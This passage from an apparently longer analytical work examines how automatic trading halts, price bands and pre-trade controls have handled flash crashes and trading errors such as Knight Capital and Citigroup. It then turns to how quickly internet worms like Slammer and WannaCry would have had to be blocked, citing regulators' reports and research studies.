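A five-second pause is too short for a person to investigate anything, though it is several hundred times as long as a price change in Chicago then took to affect orders in New York. The advisory committee worried about this because many firms had programmed their systems to shut down in extreme conditions until senior staff reviewed and restarted them. If most buyers had been waiting for that review, a series of five-second pauses would have ended before any of them returned. The committee suggested adding a second, longer pause if the first one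 failed to attract buyers.

### Pauses and price bands for single shares

In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had its own speed bumps, which switched a share from automatic to manual trading when its price moved far enough, while a market maker looked for more buyers. Other exchanges kept trading automatically. Duffy argued that sell orders went to those exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Schapiro reported both this complaint and the opposite view, that the slowdown attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

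From June 2010, if a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, every US exchange stopped trading it for at least five minutes. In September the exchanges extended the rule to the Russell 1000, an index of large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds. But the rule let the trade that triggered it go through, so one mistaken order could produce an absurd price and stop trading in a healthy share. The pause also lasted the full five minutes even if buyers returned at once.

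Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved in 2012 and the exchanges began using in 2013, prevents trades at absurd prices by blocking those outside a band around a share's average trade price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most shares in large companies priced above $3 and 10% for most others. It is wider for low-priced shares and for some shares near the close.

Suppose Accenture's shares have averaged $40.00, roughly as they had before their collapse in 2010. Their band runs from $38.00 to $42.00. A large sell order can trade with waiting buyers down to $38.00 but no lower, so it cannot trade with the one-cent offers to buy. If the lowest offer to sell anywhere in the market is $38.00 and nobody takes it, the shares enter a "limit state". Trading can continue inside the band. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at the limit or the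 sellers withdraw them, the limit state ends. Otherwise the exchange that lists the shares declares a five-minute pause, then reopens trading with an auction.

Because the band follows the recent average, it stops sudden drops better than steady ones. If a share falls by 1.5% a minute, its average over the last five minutes is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago, or about 3.75% above the current price. The share can keep falling at that pace without reaching a 5% limit. The broad market fell more slowly in 2010, by 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes, so a fund like SPY would probably have stayed inside its band.

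Under the revised market-wide rule, in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close stops trading in US shares, options and stock-index futures for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The index was down more than 8% at its low on 6 May 2010, so this rule would have halted the market that afternoon, but only near the end of the fall.

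### Four halts in March 2020

Westlaw Journal's *2020 hindsight* notes that the market-wide halt had taken effect on only one day before 2020, and then took effect four times in March 2020. These halts came on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, when the S&P 500 fell 7% as investors reacted to the pandemic. The first two came within minutes of the opening and the third within seconds. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on 16 March.

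The World Federation of Exchanges studied these halts and concluded that they helped relieve pressure on the market. It is a trade body whose members run the halts, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The month is also a poor test of how halts handle machine-speed failures. Investors had real news to absorb and the fall continued for weeks, so a recovery after any one halt could not show that the earlier price had been a mistake.

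Limiting only one of two linked markets also caused problems in March 2020. Outside normal hours, index futures could move only a limited distance from a reference price, while SPY kept trading freely, so their prices diverged. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, which gives a trading firm's view of the rules, reports that every time the limit ended, the futures price moved to the level SPY already implied. The limit hid the fall from anyone looking only at futures, and firms that could not use SPY lost a way to protect themselves.

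Longer trading hours make this problem more important. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade US shares for 23 hours each weekday, and both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq announced plans for nearly continuous weekday trading. At that time, Limit Up-Limit Down and the market-wide halt applied only during the normal session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Fewer orders wait in the book at night, so a sale of a given size moves the price further than it would during the day.

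### Can a limit draw prices towards it?

The main objection to halts is that they may cause the price falls they are meant to contain. If traders expect a halt soon, people who need to sell will hurry and buyers may wait. Both reactions push the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

The SEC examined whether the prospect of a halt made traders rush to trade on 27 October 1997, and found mixed evidence. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first threshold, then recovered by about 70 points. There was no rush of trading just before the halt at 2:36. Several firms' trading models did not take the threshold into account, and their staff could not have added it that afternoon.

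After trading resumed at 3:06, S&P 500 shares fell about three times as fast as before the halt, and the Dow reached the second threshold 24 minutes later. Almost every firm the SEC interviewed said that this threshold had strongly attracted prices, because reaching it would end the day's trading. But the fall did not steadily accelerate as the Dow neared the threshold, whereas a simple magnet effect would have caused it to.

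Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing give a more precise argument in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. This is safe while the market is open, because the optimists can sell as the price falls and repay their loans. Once the market closes, they cannot sell, and a large enough fall before it reopens would leave them unable to repay. They must therefore repay their loans by the time trading stops. The pessimists then have to hold more shares than they wanted, and they will do so only at a price they consider fair. As a result, the pessimists set the price at the moment of closure, even if they own a small part of the market's wealth.

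A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose optimists own nearly everything and value a share at $100, while pessimists always value it 4% lower. The price starts at about $100, and the market closes if it falls to $93. Without the closure rule, the price would reach $93 only if bad news reduced the optimists' valuation by 7%. With the rule, the price at closure must equal the pessimists' valuation, which is $93 when the optimists' is $96.88. News that lowers valuations by only 3.1% is therefore enough to close the market, and the price falls by 7%, more than twice as much as the news justifies.

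In the full model, traders foresee this, so the price is lower and more volatile even before the limit is near. The effect is strongest when the pessimists own little, because the price can then move furthest. But the model assumes that a buyer is always available at the right price, so it can measure a harm from halts but not the benefit claimed for Stop Logic. It also describes a closure that lasts until the end of trading, and a borrower who cannot sell for five seconds runs much less risk than one who cannot sell until the next day.

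China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known case for the objection. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, regulators introduced a 15-minute halt if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and a closure for the day if it moved 7%. The index fell 5% that afternoon and reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% again and reached 7% about two minutes after the halt ended, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

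Bad economic news and a falling currency would have pushed Chinese shares down anyway, and prices kept falling that month without the rule. But the speed of the second fall on both days is harder to explain without a rush to sell before the closure. China's thresholds were close to ones that US regulators had already abandoned. The US thresholds were about 4.5% and 7% in 1997, and the SEC concluded that the second might have sped up the market's fall that year.

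Prices reached the second threshold on all three days when it was only two or three percentage points beyond the first and closed the market for the day. They never reached it on the four days in March 2020, when it was six points beyond the first and triggered only another 15-minute halt. These seven days cannot prove that a magnet effect caused the difference, because a more distant threshold is harder to reach anyway. But they suggest leaving a wide gap between the two thresholds and closing the market for the day only in extreme cases.

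Evidence from single shares suggests that anticipating a pause can also help. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) used Nasdaq order books to study the pauses introduced after May 2010. It found that the rule's existence acted as a safeguard because traders behaved differently when a pause was possible. However, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher after the pauses themselves.

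### Conditions for a halt at machine speed

A halt fast enough for a market like the E-mini has to start automatically, based on something a computer can measure at once. Stop Logic measured how far a chain of orders would move the price, which required no judgement about who was selling or why. A trigger this simple will sometimes stop trading for no good reason, so each halt has to do little enough harm that people will tolerate the mistakes. Someone also has to keep adjusting the threshold, or it will become outdated, as the Dow's did between 1988 and 1997.

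The authority to halt trading has to exist before a failure. The Chicago exchange had already decided that its matching engine could pause trading, so nobody had to find the right official or obtain consent during the crash. The share exchanges chose their 60% cutoff for cancelling trades only after the market closed on 6 May. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee thought that uncertainty about cancellations made the crash worse, since traders who bought at low prices could not know whether their purchases would stand. When a rule is published in advance, the owners of trading programs can plan for it and design the programs accordingly.

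A halt must also cover every place where the same trading can continue. In New York in 2010, sellers could move to another exchange, and in March 2020 they could move from futures to SPY. Full coverage is easier in stock markets because nearly all trading passes through a limited number of known matching engines, an advantage that a halt for AI agents might lack.

Restarting trading can be as hard as stopping it. An auction can match buyers and sellers before continuous trading resumes, but it needs enough orders to produce a sensible price. Halts in August 2015 and October 2016 made matters worse, partly because traders lost prices they relied on for trading elsewhere. The length of a halt should therefore depend on who has to act before trading can safely resume. Programs that are still running may need only seconds to submit new orders, but a firm whose staff must check and restart its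 systems needs minutes.

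## Trading failures after the 2010 reforms

Trading halts respond to prices, so they cannot stop a faulty program until its orders have moved the market. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to catch such orders earlier. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their systems must block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify each year that these controls comply with the rule.

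### Knight Capital

The rule was fully in force by the end of November 2011. Eight months later, on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital traded by mistake for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The firm normally handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

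Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. A function called Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the original. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work, so on that server the setting still activated Power Peg.

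At 8:01 a.m. on the day of the launch, Knight's system began sending automated e-mails to a group of staff. By the market open at 9:30, it had sent 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The first came 89 minutes before the open, and the warning was far more specific than anything traders had before the flash crash.

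Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received. From 212 customer orders, Knight's router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 shares, or about 19,000 trades per order. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began making the same error. The administrators who switched off their mail during the Morris worm had also made the problem worse by acting on a reasonable guess about its cause.

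Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

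The market access rule already required the control that Knight lacked, an automatic stop linked to a firm-wide limit. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect, but mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with changes that were, in the SEC's words, "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

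Knight agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss from the accident, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss.

### Twelve minutes in US Treasuries

The market-wide halt and the pauses for single shares did not apply to US Treasury securities, which are federal government debt. Treasury futures trade on an exchange in Chicago, while the securities themselves trade in a linked "cash" market, partly on electronic platforms used by banks and fast trading firms. In 2014 the futures exchange had circuit breakers but the cash platforms did not, according to *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve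 Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC.

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasuries dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99% in the next five. A security's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year security by roughly 1.4%. Many shares move that much on an ordinary day, but Treasuries trade in the most liquid government securities market in the world. The yield's range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, and each followed a major announcement, such as the coordinated interest rate cuts of October 2008.

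The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly disappointing retail sales report at 8:30 a.m. Past reactions suggest it should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. The sharpest moves came more than an hour after the report.

As with the E-mini in 2010, trading in Treasuries surged while the supply of waiting orders shrank. During the twelve minutes, volume was 6 to 10 times its normal level, and the quantity of waiting orders was about a fifth of its average for the year. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered almost nothing for sale in the cash market. The fast firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered much smaller quantities.

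However, the agencies' staff had records of individual firms' trades and orders, and they found no order of highly unusual size, comparable to Waddell & Reed's selling program, that could have driven the price. Stop-loss orders played little part, and the different types of firm ended the twelve minutes with only modest changes in their holdings. While prices were rising, about 15% of the volume in ten-year securities on the cash platform came from firms trading with themselves, which transferred no ownership, perhaps because one firm's programs were matching each other's orders. Just before the sharp move, a few firms had also cancelled a very large number of futures orders, which slowed the exchange's matching engine. The staff could not say whether the self-trading or the cancellations mattered, and they identified no single cause.

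The cash market had no rules for halting trading, which was a clear gap in coverage but may not explain what happened. Futures and cash prices stayed closely linked and both markets traded continuously throughout, so the circuit breakers that did exist in the futures market did not interrupt the move. The same rules on the cash platforms would probably have made no difference. Stop Logic had interrupted a fall that took half a second, while this move took six minutes and passed through every price on the way.

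The five agencies proposed further study, a review of the rules and of firms' risk controls, better data and closer coordination between regulators, but not a trading halt. Their own analysis lacked data on the large market in which dealers trade with their customers. Since July 2017, US brokers have had to report their Treasury trades to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. These reports make such events easier to explain afterward but do not slow them down.

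### Funds without share prices

On Monday 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after markets fell around the world. The revised market-wide halt was in force by then, as was Limit Up-Limit Down, the system of price bands and five-minute pauses for individual securities. The market-wide halt was not triggered that morning, but Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities.

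Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds and similar products. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,058 such pauses in 327 products, or about three each. Market makers value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds, and arbitrageurs need the same prices to keep the fund's price in line with the value of those shares.

Many of those share prices were not yet available at 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading in some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Suppose a fund holds equal dollar amounts of ten companies' shares and closed at $100 on Friday. On Monday, six of the shares are trading 8% lower and four have not opened. If those four open unchanged, the fund is worth $95.20. If they open 20% lower, it is worth $87.20. A careful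 market maker will bid near the bottom of that range or not at all, so anyone who insists on selling the fund pushes its price far below the likely value of its holdings.

A sale like that could trigger a trading pause, meant to give buyers time to return. But Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. With few buyers, a fund could reopen at a poor price and soon pause again. During a pause, anyone who used the fund's price to value or hedge something else could no longer do so.

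Missing share prices cannot be the whole explanation. The fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq-listed share had opened on time. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products were never paused. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary by SEC staff, adds that waiting orders in these products were more than 90% below normal just after the opening, while trading volume was several times higher than usual. A rush of sellers who cared little about price would have caused trouble even if every share had opened on time.

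The late openings also kept the market-wide halt from taking effect. The halt required a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index, and the index provider generally used prices only from the exchange where each share was listed. If a share had not opened there, the index used Friday's closing price. If 35% of the index by value had not opened and the rest had fallen 8%, the published index would be down only 5.2%. Its largest fall that day was 5.2%, while SPY, which tracks the same shares, was down 7.8% at its low. A trigger based on current prices from all the exchanges would have stopped the whole market at about 9:35. It is doubtful that this would have helped, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40.

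The exchanges later changed their rules, and a paused share or fund now stays paused everywhere until the exchange that lists it reopens it. If buyers and sellers do not match in the reopening auction, that exchange extends the auction and accepts a wider range of prices.

### Sterling and the missing futures price

Currencies have no central exchange. Banks and trading firms quote prices on several electronic platforms, and no authority can halt trading on all of them. But currency futures trade mainly on CME's exchange in Chicago, which pauses trading automatically when prices move too fast.

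Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) tested how much of the fall the selling could explain. They used past trading to estimate how far a given excess of sell orders moves the exchange rate. By that estimate, the orders they observed should have lowered sterling by between 1% and 2.9%. This fits the first 15 seconds, when sterling fell 1.8%, but leaves more than two-thirds of the full drop unexplained.

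One possible reason is that the pause in futures trading removed a price that other traders relied on. Some market makers are thought to use the futures price as a guide when setting their cash-market prices. The Bank for International Settlements, a forum for central banks, investigated the crash. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* quotes a passage saying that heavy selling helped to stop the futures market and use up the few buy orders on the main cash platform. Firms that depended on data from either venue then withdrew, which left even fewer buyers.

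The evidence for this chain is indirect. In *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, the working paper behind the blog post, Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) say only that the unexplained part of the fall "might support" it. The fall also came while banks' sterling specialists in London were asleep, and the staff on duty in Asia had lower risk limits and less experience of which trading programs suited such conditions. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* blames investment banks and other dealers for leaving the market, whatever their reasons.

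A cleaner test came nine years later, on 28 November 2025, when a cooling failure at a data centre stopped all of CME's markets for about 11 hours. Currency movements had not caused the stoppage, so any change in currency trading was a result of it. FX Markets' *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reports that at least one trading firm had to stop quoting currency prices because it had no futures data. A Swiss National Bank study, reported by Stockopedia, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for the euro against the dollar grew to between three and eight times its usual width. The outage also took down EBS, a major cash platform for the euro, so the missing futures prices cannot account for the whole effect. The outage does show that the dependence suspected in 2016 was real and that firms had not removed it since.

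Trading in sterling had stayed orderly during a larger shock earlier in 2016, when the currency fell by a record 11% over two trading days after the vote to leave the European Union. In the speech *Market Functioning*, the Bank of England's head of markets gives much of the credit to preparation (Salmon, 2017). Dealers knew the date of the vote in advance, unlike that of the October fall, so they had reduced their positions, adjusted their programs and decided what they would do if sterling moved sharply.

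Officials responded to the sterling crash by setting standards. The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) explains that lessons from the crash went into the FX Global Code, a code of conduct for currency traders. The code covers the disruption a firm's trading may cause, the supervision of trading programs, and how to determine the lowest price in a flash event, but it does not provide a way to stop trading. Determining the lowest price mattered because data providers disagreed about whether sterling had fallen to 1.12 dollars or 1.06.

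Currencies have had more sudden falls since. On 2 January 2019, after Apple warned of weak sales in China, the Australian dollar lost 3.5% while the yen jumped, and both moves reversed within the Asian trading day, according to The Conversation. On 26 September 2022, sterling dropped to a record low of about 1.03 dollars, again in Asian hours. Sheridan (2022), in *GBP/USD crash, under 1.0400*, ruled out a typing error and attributed the fall to plain selling. The British government had announced large tax cuts three days earlier, so this was probably a reaction to news rather than a flash event. But futures trading paused, as it had in 2016, so traders again lost the futures price during a sharp fall.

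### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had separate fields for the order's value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed the value into the units field. At an index price of about $7,650, 58 million units came to $444 billion.

British rules by then required firms to set trading limits and prevent mistaken orders, much as the market access rule did in the United States. Citigroup had many such controls, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order passed through them. At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks that a trader could override, and the trader overrode all of them at once. "Hard" blocks, which no trader could override, removed $248 billion of the order. A second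 window then displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system rejected a few more orders and began selling the remaining $189 billion.

Citigroup's program sold only $1.4 billion before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything at 9:10. The program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, and other controls suspended $163 billion of the orders while it ran. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Spreading the sales gave the trader time to limit the firm's loss, but most of the damage to prices came before anyone at the firm understood what was happening, and staff searched the newswires for the cause of the fall while the program was still selling.

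Two groups were supposed to catch such an error as it happened. The first, which usually watched the firm's own orders, had handed over to colleagues on a British public holiday because of staff leave, and those colleagues did not act on 284 automatic messages about oversized orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the second group's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the remaining eight looked minor. The second group e-mailed the first at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when no one had replied.

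Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order. This simple control would have stopped all $444 billion, and the firm's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013. London did have a hard limit for each share in the basket, but it was set at $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million. The firm had also raised the threshold of another important control when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

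In May 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to the law chambers 11KBW (2024).

At both Knight and Citigroup, a control produced warnings that someone could have acted on. Knight's warnings went to people who did not read them, and Citigroup's trader received so many that the trader dismissed them together. Both firms needed a limit that stopped the orders automatically, since more warnings would not have helped.

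### False news and forced sales in 2025

On 7 April 2025, with shares falling because of new US tariffs, social media posts wrongly reported that a White House adviser had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs. Television and a news agency repeated the claim. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% that morning, jumped to a gain of more than 3%, then fell back when the White House denied the report.

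None of the reforms since 2010 was designed for this. The market-wide halt applies only to falls. Brokers' pre-trade checks screen for mistaken orders, but traders meant to send these orders, and the trading programs were working as designed. Ignoring the headline would not clearly have been a better policy either, because two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause, and the index rose 9.5%.

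Cryptocurrency markets had a more mechanical failure on 10 October 2025. It began with real news, a threat of additional 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, made on a Friday after US stock exchanges had closed. Crypto exchanges trade all the time, and many of their customers had borrowed to increase their bets. When losses on such a bet nearly use up the customer's collateral, the exchange's software closes the position automatically, often by selling. The sale lowers the price and brings other borrowers closer to having their positions closed too. Stop-loss orders set each other off in the same way in 2010. Within about a day, exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions, the largest total recorded up to then.

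Trading was also split among exchanges, as it had been for US shares in 2010. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token meant to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had used the token as collateral lost positions because of this local price, and Binance later compensated some of them. No trading halt covered all the exchanges, and no regulator had the authority to order one.

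### Where the next failure appears

Failures have seldom recurred where someone fixed them. On the evening of 5 December 2018, E-mini prices fell 2.5% in the three minutes after trading opened. According to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), the exchange paused trading several times for ten seconds and rejected orders that would accept any price. Prices recovered. No US share crash since 2010 has produced one-cent trades on the scale seen that year.

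Later failures have mostly occurred in markets that the 2010 reforms did not cover. *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) lists nine sudden market moves between the 2010 crash and the end of 2016. Six were in currencies, two in Treasuries and one in options on US shares. The presentation is mainly about currencies, so the list may overrepresent them. The list also includes the Swiss franc's jump in January 2015, whose obvious cause was the central bank's decision to stop holding the franc down.

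Fast electronic trading was spreading into Treasuries and currencies regardless of the reforms, and that alone would make flash events there more likely, so this does not prove that repairing one market pushes failures into another. The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) describes such events in a broader range of markets than before, but does not link this to the reforms in shares. There is no sign that anything done after 2010 contributed to the Treasury event.

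At both Knight and Citigroup, someone had already seen the general danger but dealt with only one instance of it. Knight fixed its test data problem but left its router without a limit, and Citigroup had the right block in New York but not in London.

In August 2015 and the sterling crash, by contrast, the halts themselves probably helped spread the disruption. A halt protects people trading the paused share or future, but it also removes a price that others use to value something else, and they may stop trading too. Regulators therefore cannot solve the problem just by adding halts one market at a time. Unless linked markets stop and restart together, each new halt can deprive traders elsewhere of a price they depend on.

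## Stopping a worm in progress

An exchange can halt trading in a share because every order it receives passes through its matching engine, but a worm's traffic crosses thousands of separately run networks that nobody can switch off all at once. During Slammer, each site decided for itself when to filter the traffic, and almost every site decided too late.

### What a minute was worth

The table shows how many machines Slammer would already have infected if someone had blocked all of its traffic everywhere at a given moment. The numbers come from the growth equation, starting from one infected machine in a vulnerable population of 75,000. The middle column uses the published doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The right-hand column uses the growth rate that the researchers measured, 7 per minute, or a doubling about every 6 seconds.

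| Complete block after | Infected, doubling every 8.5 seconds | Infected, doubling every 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 33 |
| 60 seconds | 130 | 1,100 |
| 90 seconds | 1,500 | 24,000 |
| 120 seconds | 14,000 | 71,000 |
| 180 seconds | 73,000 | 75,000 |

A block in place after one minute would have saved nearly every machine on either estimate. After two minutes, it would have saved about 61,000 machines on the slower estimate and about 4,000 on the faster one, and after an hour it would have saved none. To keep 90% of the machines clean, the block had to be complete within 111 seconds on the slower estimate or 77 seconds on the faster one.

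The real filters went up within about an hour, too late to limit the spread. Bradner thought that in all likelihood nobody had kept even one machine from being infected.

Slammer was also unusually easy to filter. It used a port, a numbered channel for one kind of traffic, that few critical services needed, so sites could close it. Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had used the port for web pages, closing that port might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer was also easy to detect because it never stopped scanning. If it had stopped after ten minutes, it would have left 75,000 machines under an attacker's control, and people might not have noticed for hours or days.

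### Simulating a quarantine

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how fast a defence would have to be, and how much of the internet would have to take part, to contain a worm like Code Red. The simulated worm had 360,000 vulnerable hosts to find, and each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second. They ran each case at least 100 times and reported the level of infection that 95% of the runs stayed below, because a few early hits can put a worm far ahead of the average. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of the hosts in the average run, but 80% in an unlucky one. They called a defence completely effective if it held the worm to 1% of the hosts for 24 hours.

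They compared two ways of blocking a worm. In address blocking, the system identifies an infected machine and everyone else ignores all traffic from it. In content filtering, the system works out a signature, a string of data that appears in every copy of the worm, and everyone drops any packet that contains it.

Address blocking worked only if the system reacted to each infected machine within 20 minutes. That figure comes from the growth equation, in which an infected machine making 10 tries a second hits a vulnerable host once every 2^32 / (10 × 360,000) seconds, or about every 20 minutes. If the system blocks machines sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If it blocks them later, the worm keeps growing however many machines the system blocks.

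With content filtering, defenders had two hours to react. The worm's signature can be taken from the first infected machine, and once the filters have it, they block every copy at the same time, including copies on machines that nobody has identified yet. The worm spreads unchecked until then, but according to the equation it grows from one machine to only about 400 in two hours.

Faster worms leave less time for both address blocking and content filtering. To hold a worm making 100 tries a second to 10% of hosts, a system had 3 minutes to block addresses or 18 minutes to filter content. At 1,000 tries a second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. The study does not cover Slammer, but the same reasoning applies. At Slammer's measured growth rate, an infected machine found a new victim about every 8.5 seconds early on, so address blocking would have had to cut off each machine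 faster than that.

All these results assume that every machine on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues then placed the hosts that Code Red had infected on a map of 11,582 separately run networks and let only some of the networks filter. With a reaction time of two hours and filters around the customers of 75% of the networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the hosts. Filtering at the largest internet carriers was far more effective, because the ten largest alone handled about 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines. With the 40 largest taking part, the worm reached fewer than 5% of hosts.

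But a faster worm could still spread over the paths that remained unfiltered. At 100 tries a second, it infected at least 18% of the hosts even when the 100 largest carriers filtered it, and no reaction time, however short, lowered that figure. Those carriers missed about 1% of the paths or less. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red that can use 1% of the paths still spreads at a tenth of Code Red's speed, doubling about every two hours, or about ten times a day.

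### Automatic defences and false alarms

Operators of such a system could not have reacted within two minutes, so researchers looked for defences that needed no human approval. Matthew Williamson of HP Laboratories proposed limiting how fast each computer could connect to new addresses, because a scanning worm contacts thousands of unfamiliar machines, while an ordinary computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted before.

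With a limit of one new address a second, the simulated version of Code Red would have spread 10 times more slowly. Slammer, at 4,000 scans a second, would have slowed by a factor of 4,000. Its doubling time would have been roughly 7 to 9 hours, which would have given people time to respond. But an infected machine without the limit scans at full speed, and owners who had left a patch uninstalled for six months were unlikely to install a connection limit. If half of the vulnerable machines had lacked the limit, Slammer's doubling time would only have doubled, to between 12 and 17 seconds.

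Another defence, LaBrea, answered connection attempts to unused addresses and then kept the connecting machine waiting. This tied up worms like Code Red, which waited for replies, but it didn't work against Slammer, which never waited for any.

Automatically generated signatures looked more promising. During Code Red, some sites set their routers to drop any web request containing the worm's telltale text, which kept their web servers open to everyone else. But people had found that text and entered it by hand. An automatic system had to detect the worm, extract a signature and distribute it within minutes. It also had to cope with worms that rewrite themselves for each victim. If each infected machine sends out a different version, a signature stops only the copies from one machine, and content filtering is no better than address blocking.

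False alarms made people reluctant to let any of these systems act alone. Suppose a system watches a million computers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 each day. It would cut off 100 healthy machines a day, or 36,500 in a year without any worm, which is about half the number Slammer infected. A bad signature would be worse, because filters everywhere would block some kind of legitimate traffic at once. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the mistakes, but the number of infected machines doubles every few seconds in the meantime.

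Seven years after Slammer, quarantining infected computers across the internet was still only a proposal. Schneier on Security's *Internet Quarantines* (2010) discusses a version from Scott Charney of Microsoft, in which internet providers would isolate infected computers and clean them before letting them back on. Some private networks already refused to admit machines without current patches, which they could do because one organisation owned the network and set the terms for using it.

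### WannaCry, hour by hour

On Friday 12 May 2017, one person unknowingly stopped the WannaCry worm within a day of its outbreak. WannaCry spread through a flaw in how Windows computers share files, which Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, in this case $300 in Bitcoin. The attack code, called EternalBlue, had allegedly come from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen and leaked it.

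Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, published his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the next day. He wrote that the outbreak began at about 9 a.m. British time. Hutchins, who was on holiday, got up at around 10 and saw nothing unusual on a British site where researchers share reports of attacks. He went out to lunch, and when he came home at about 2:30 p.m., the site was full of reports from hospitals across the country.

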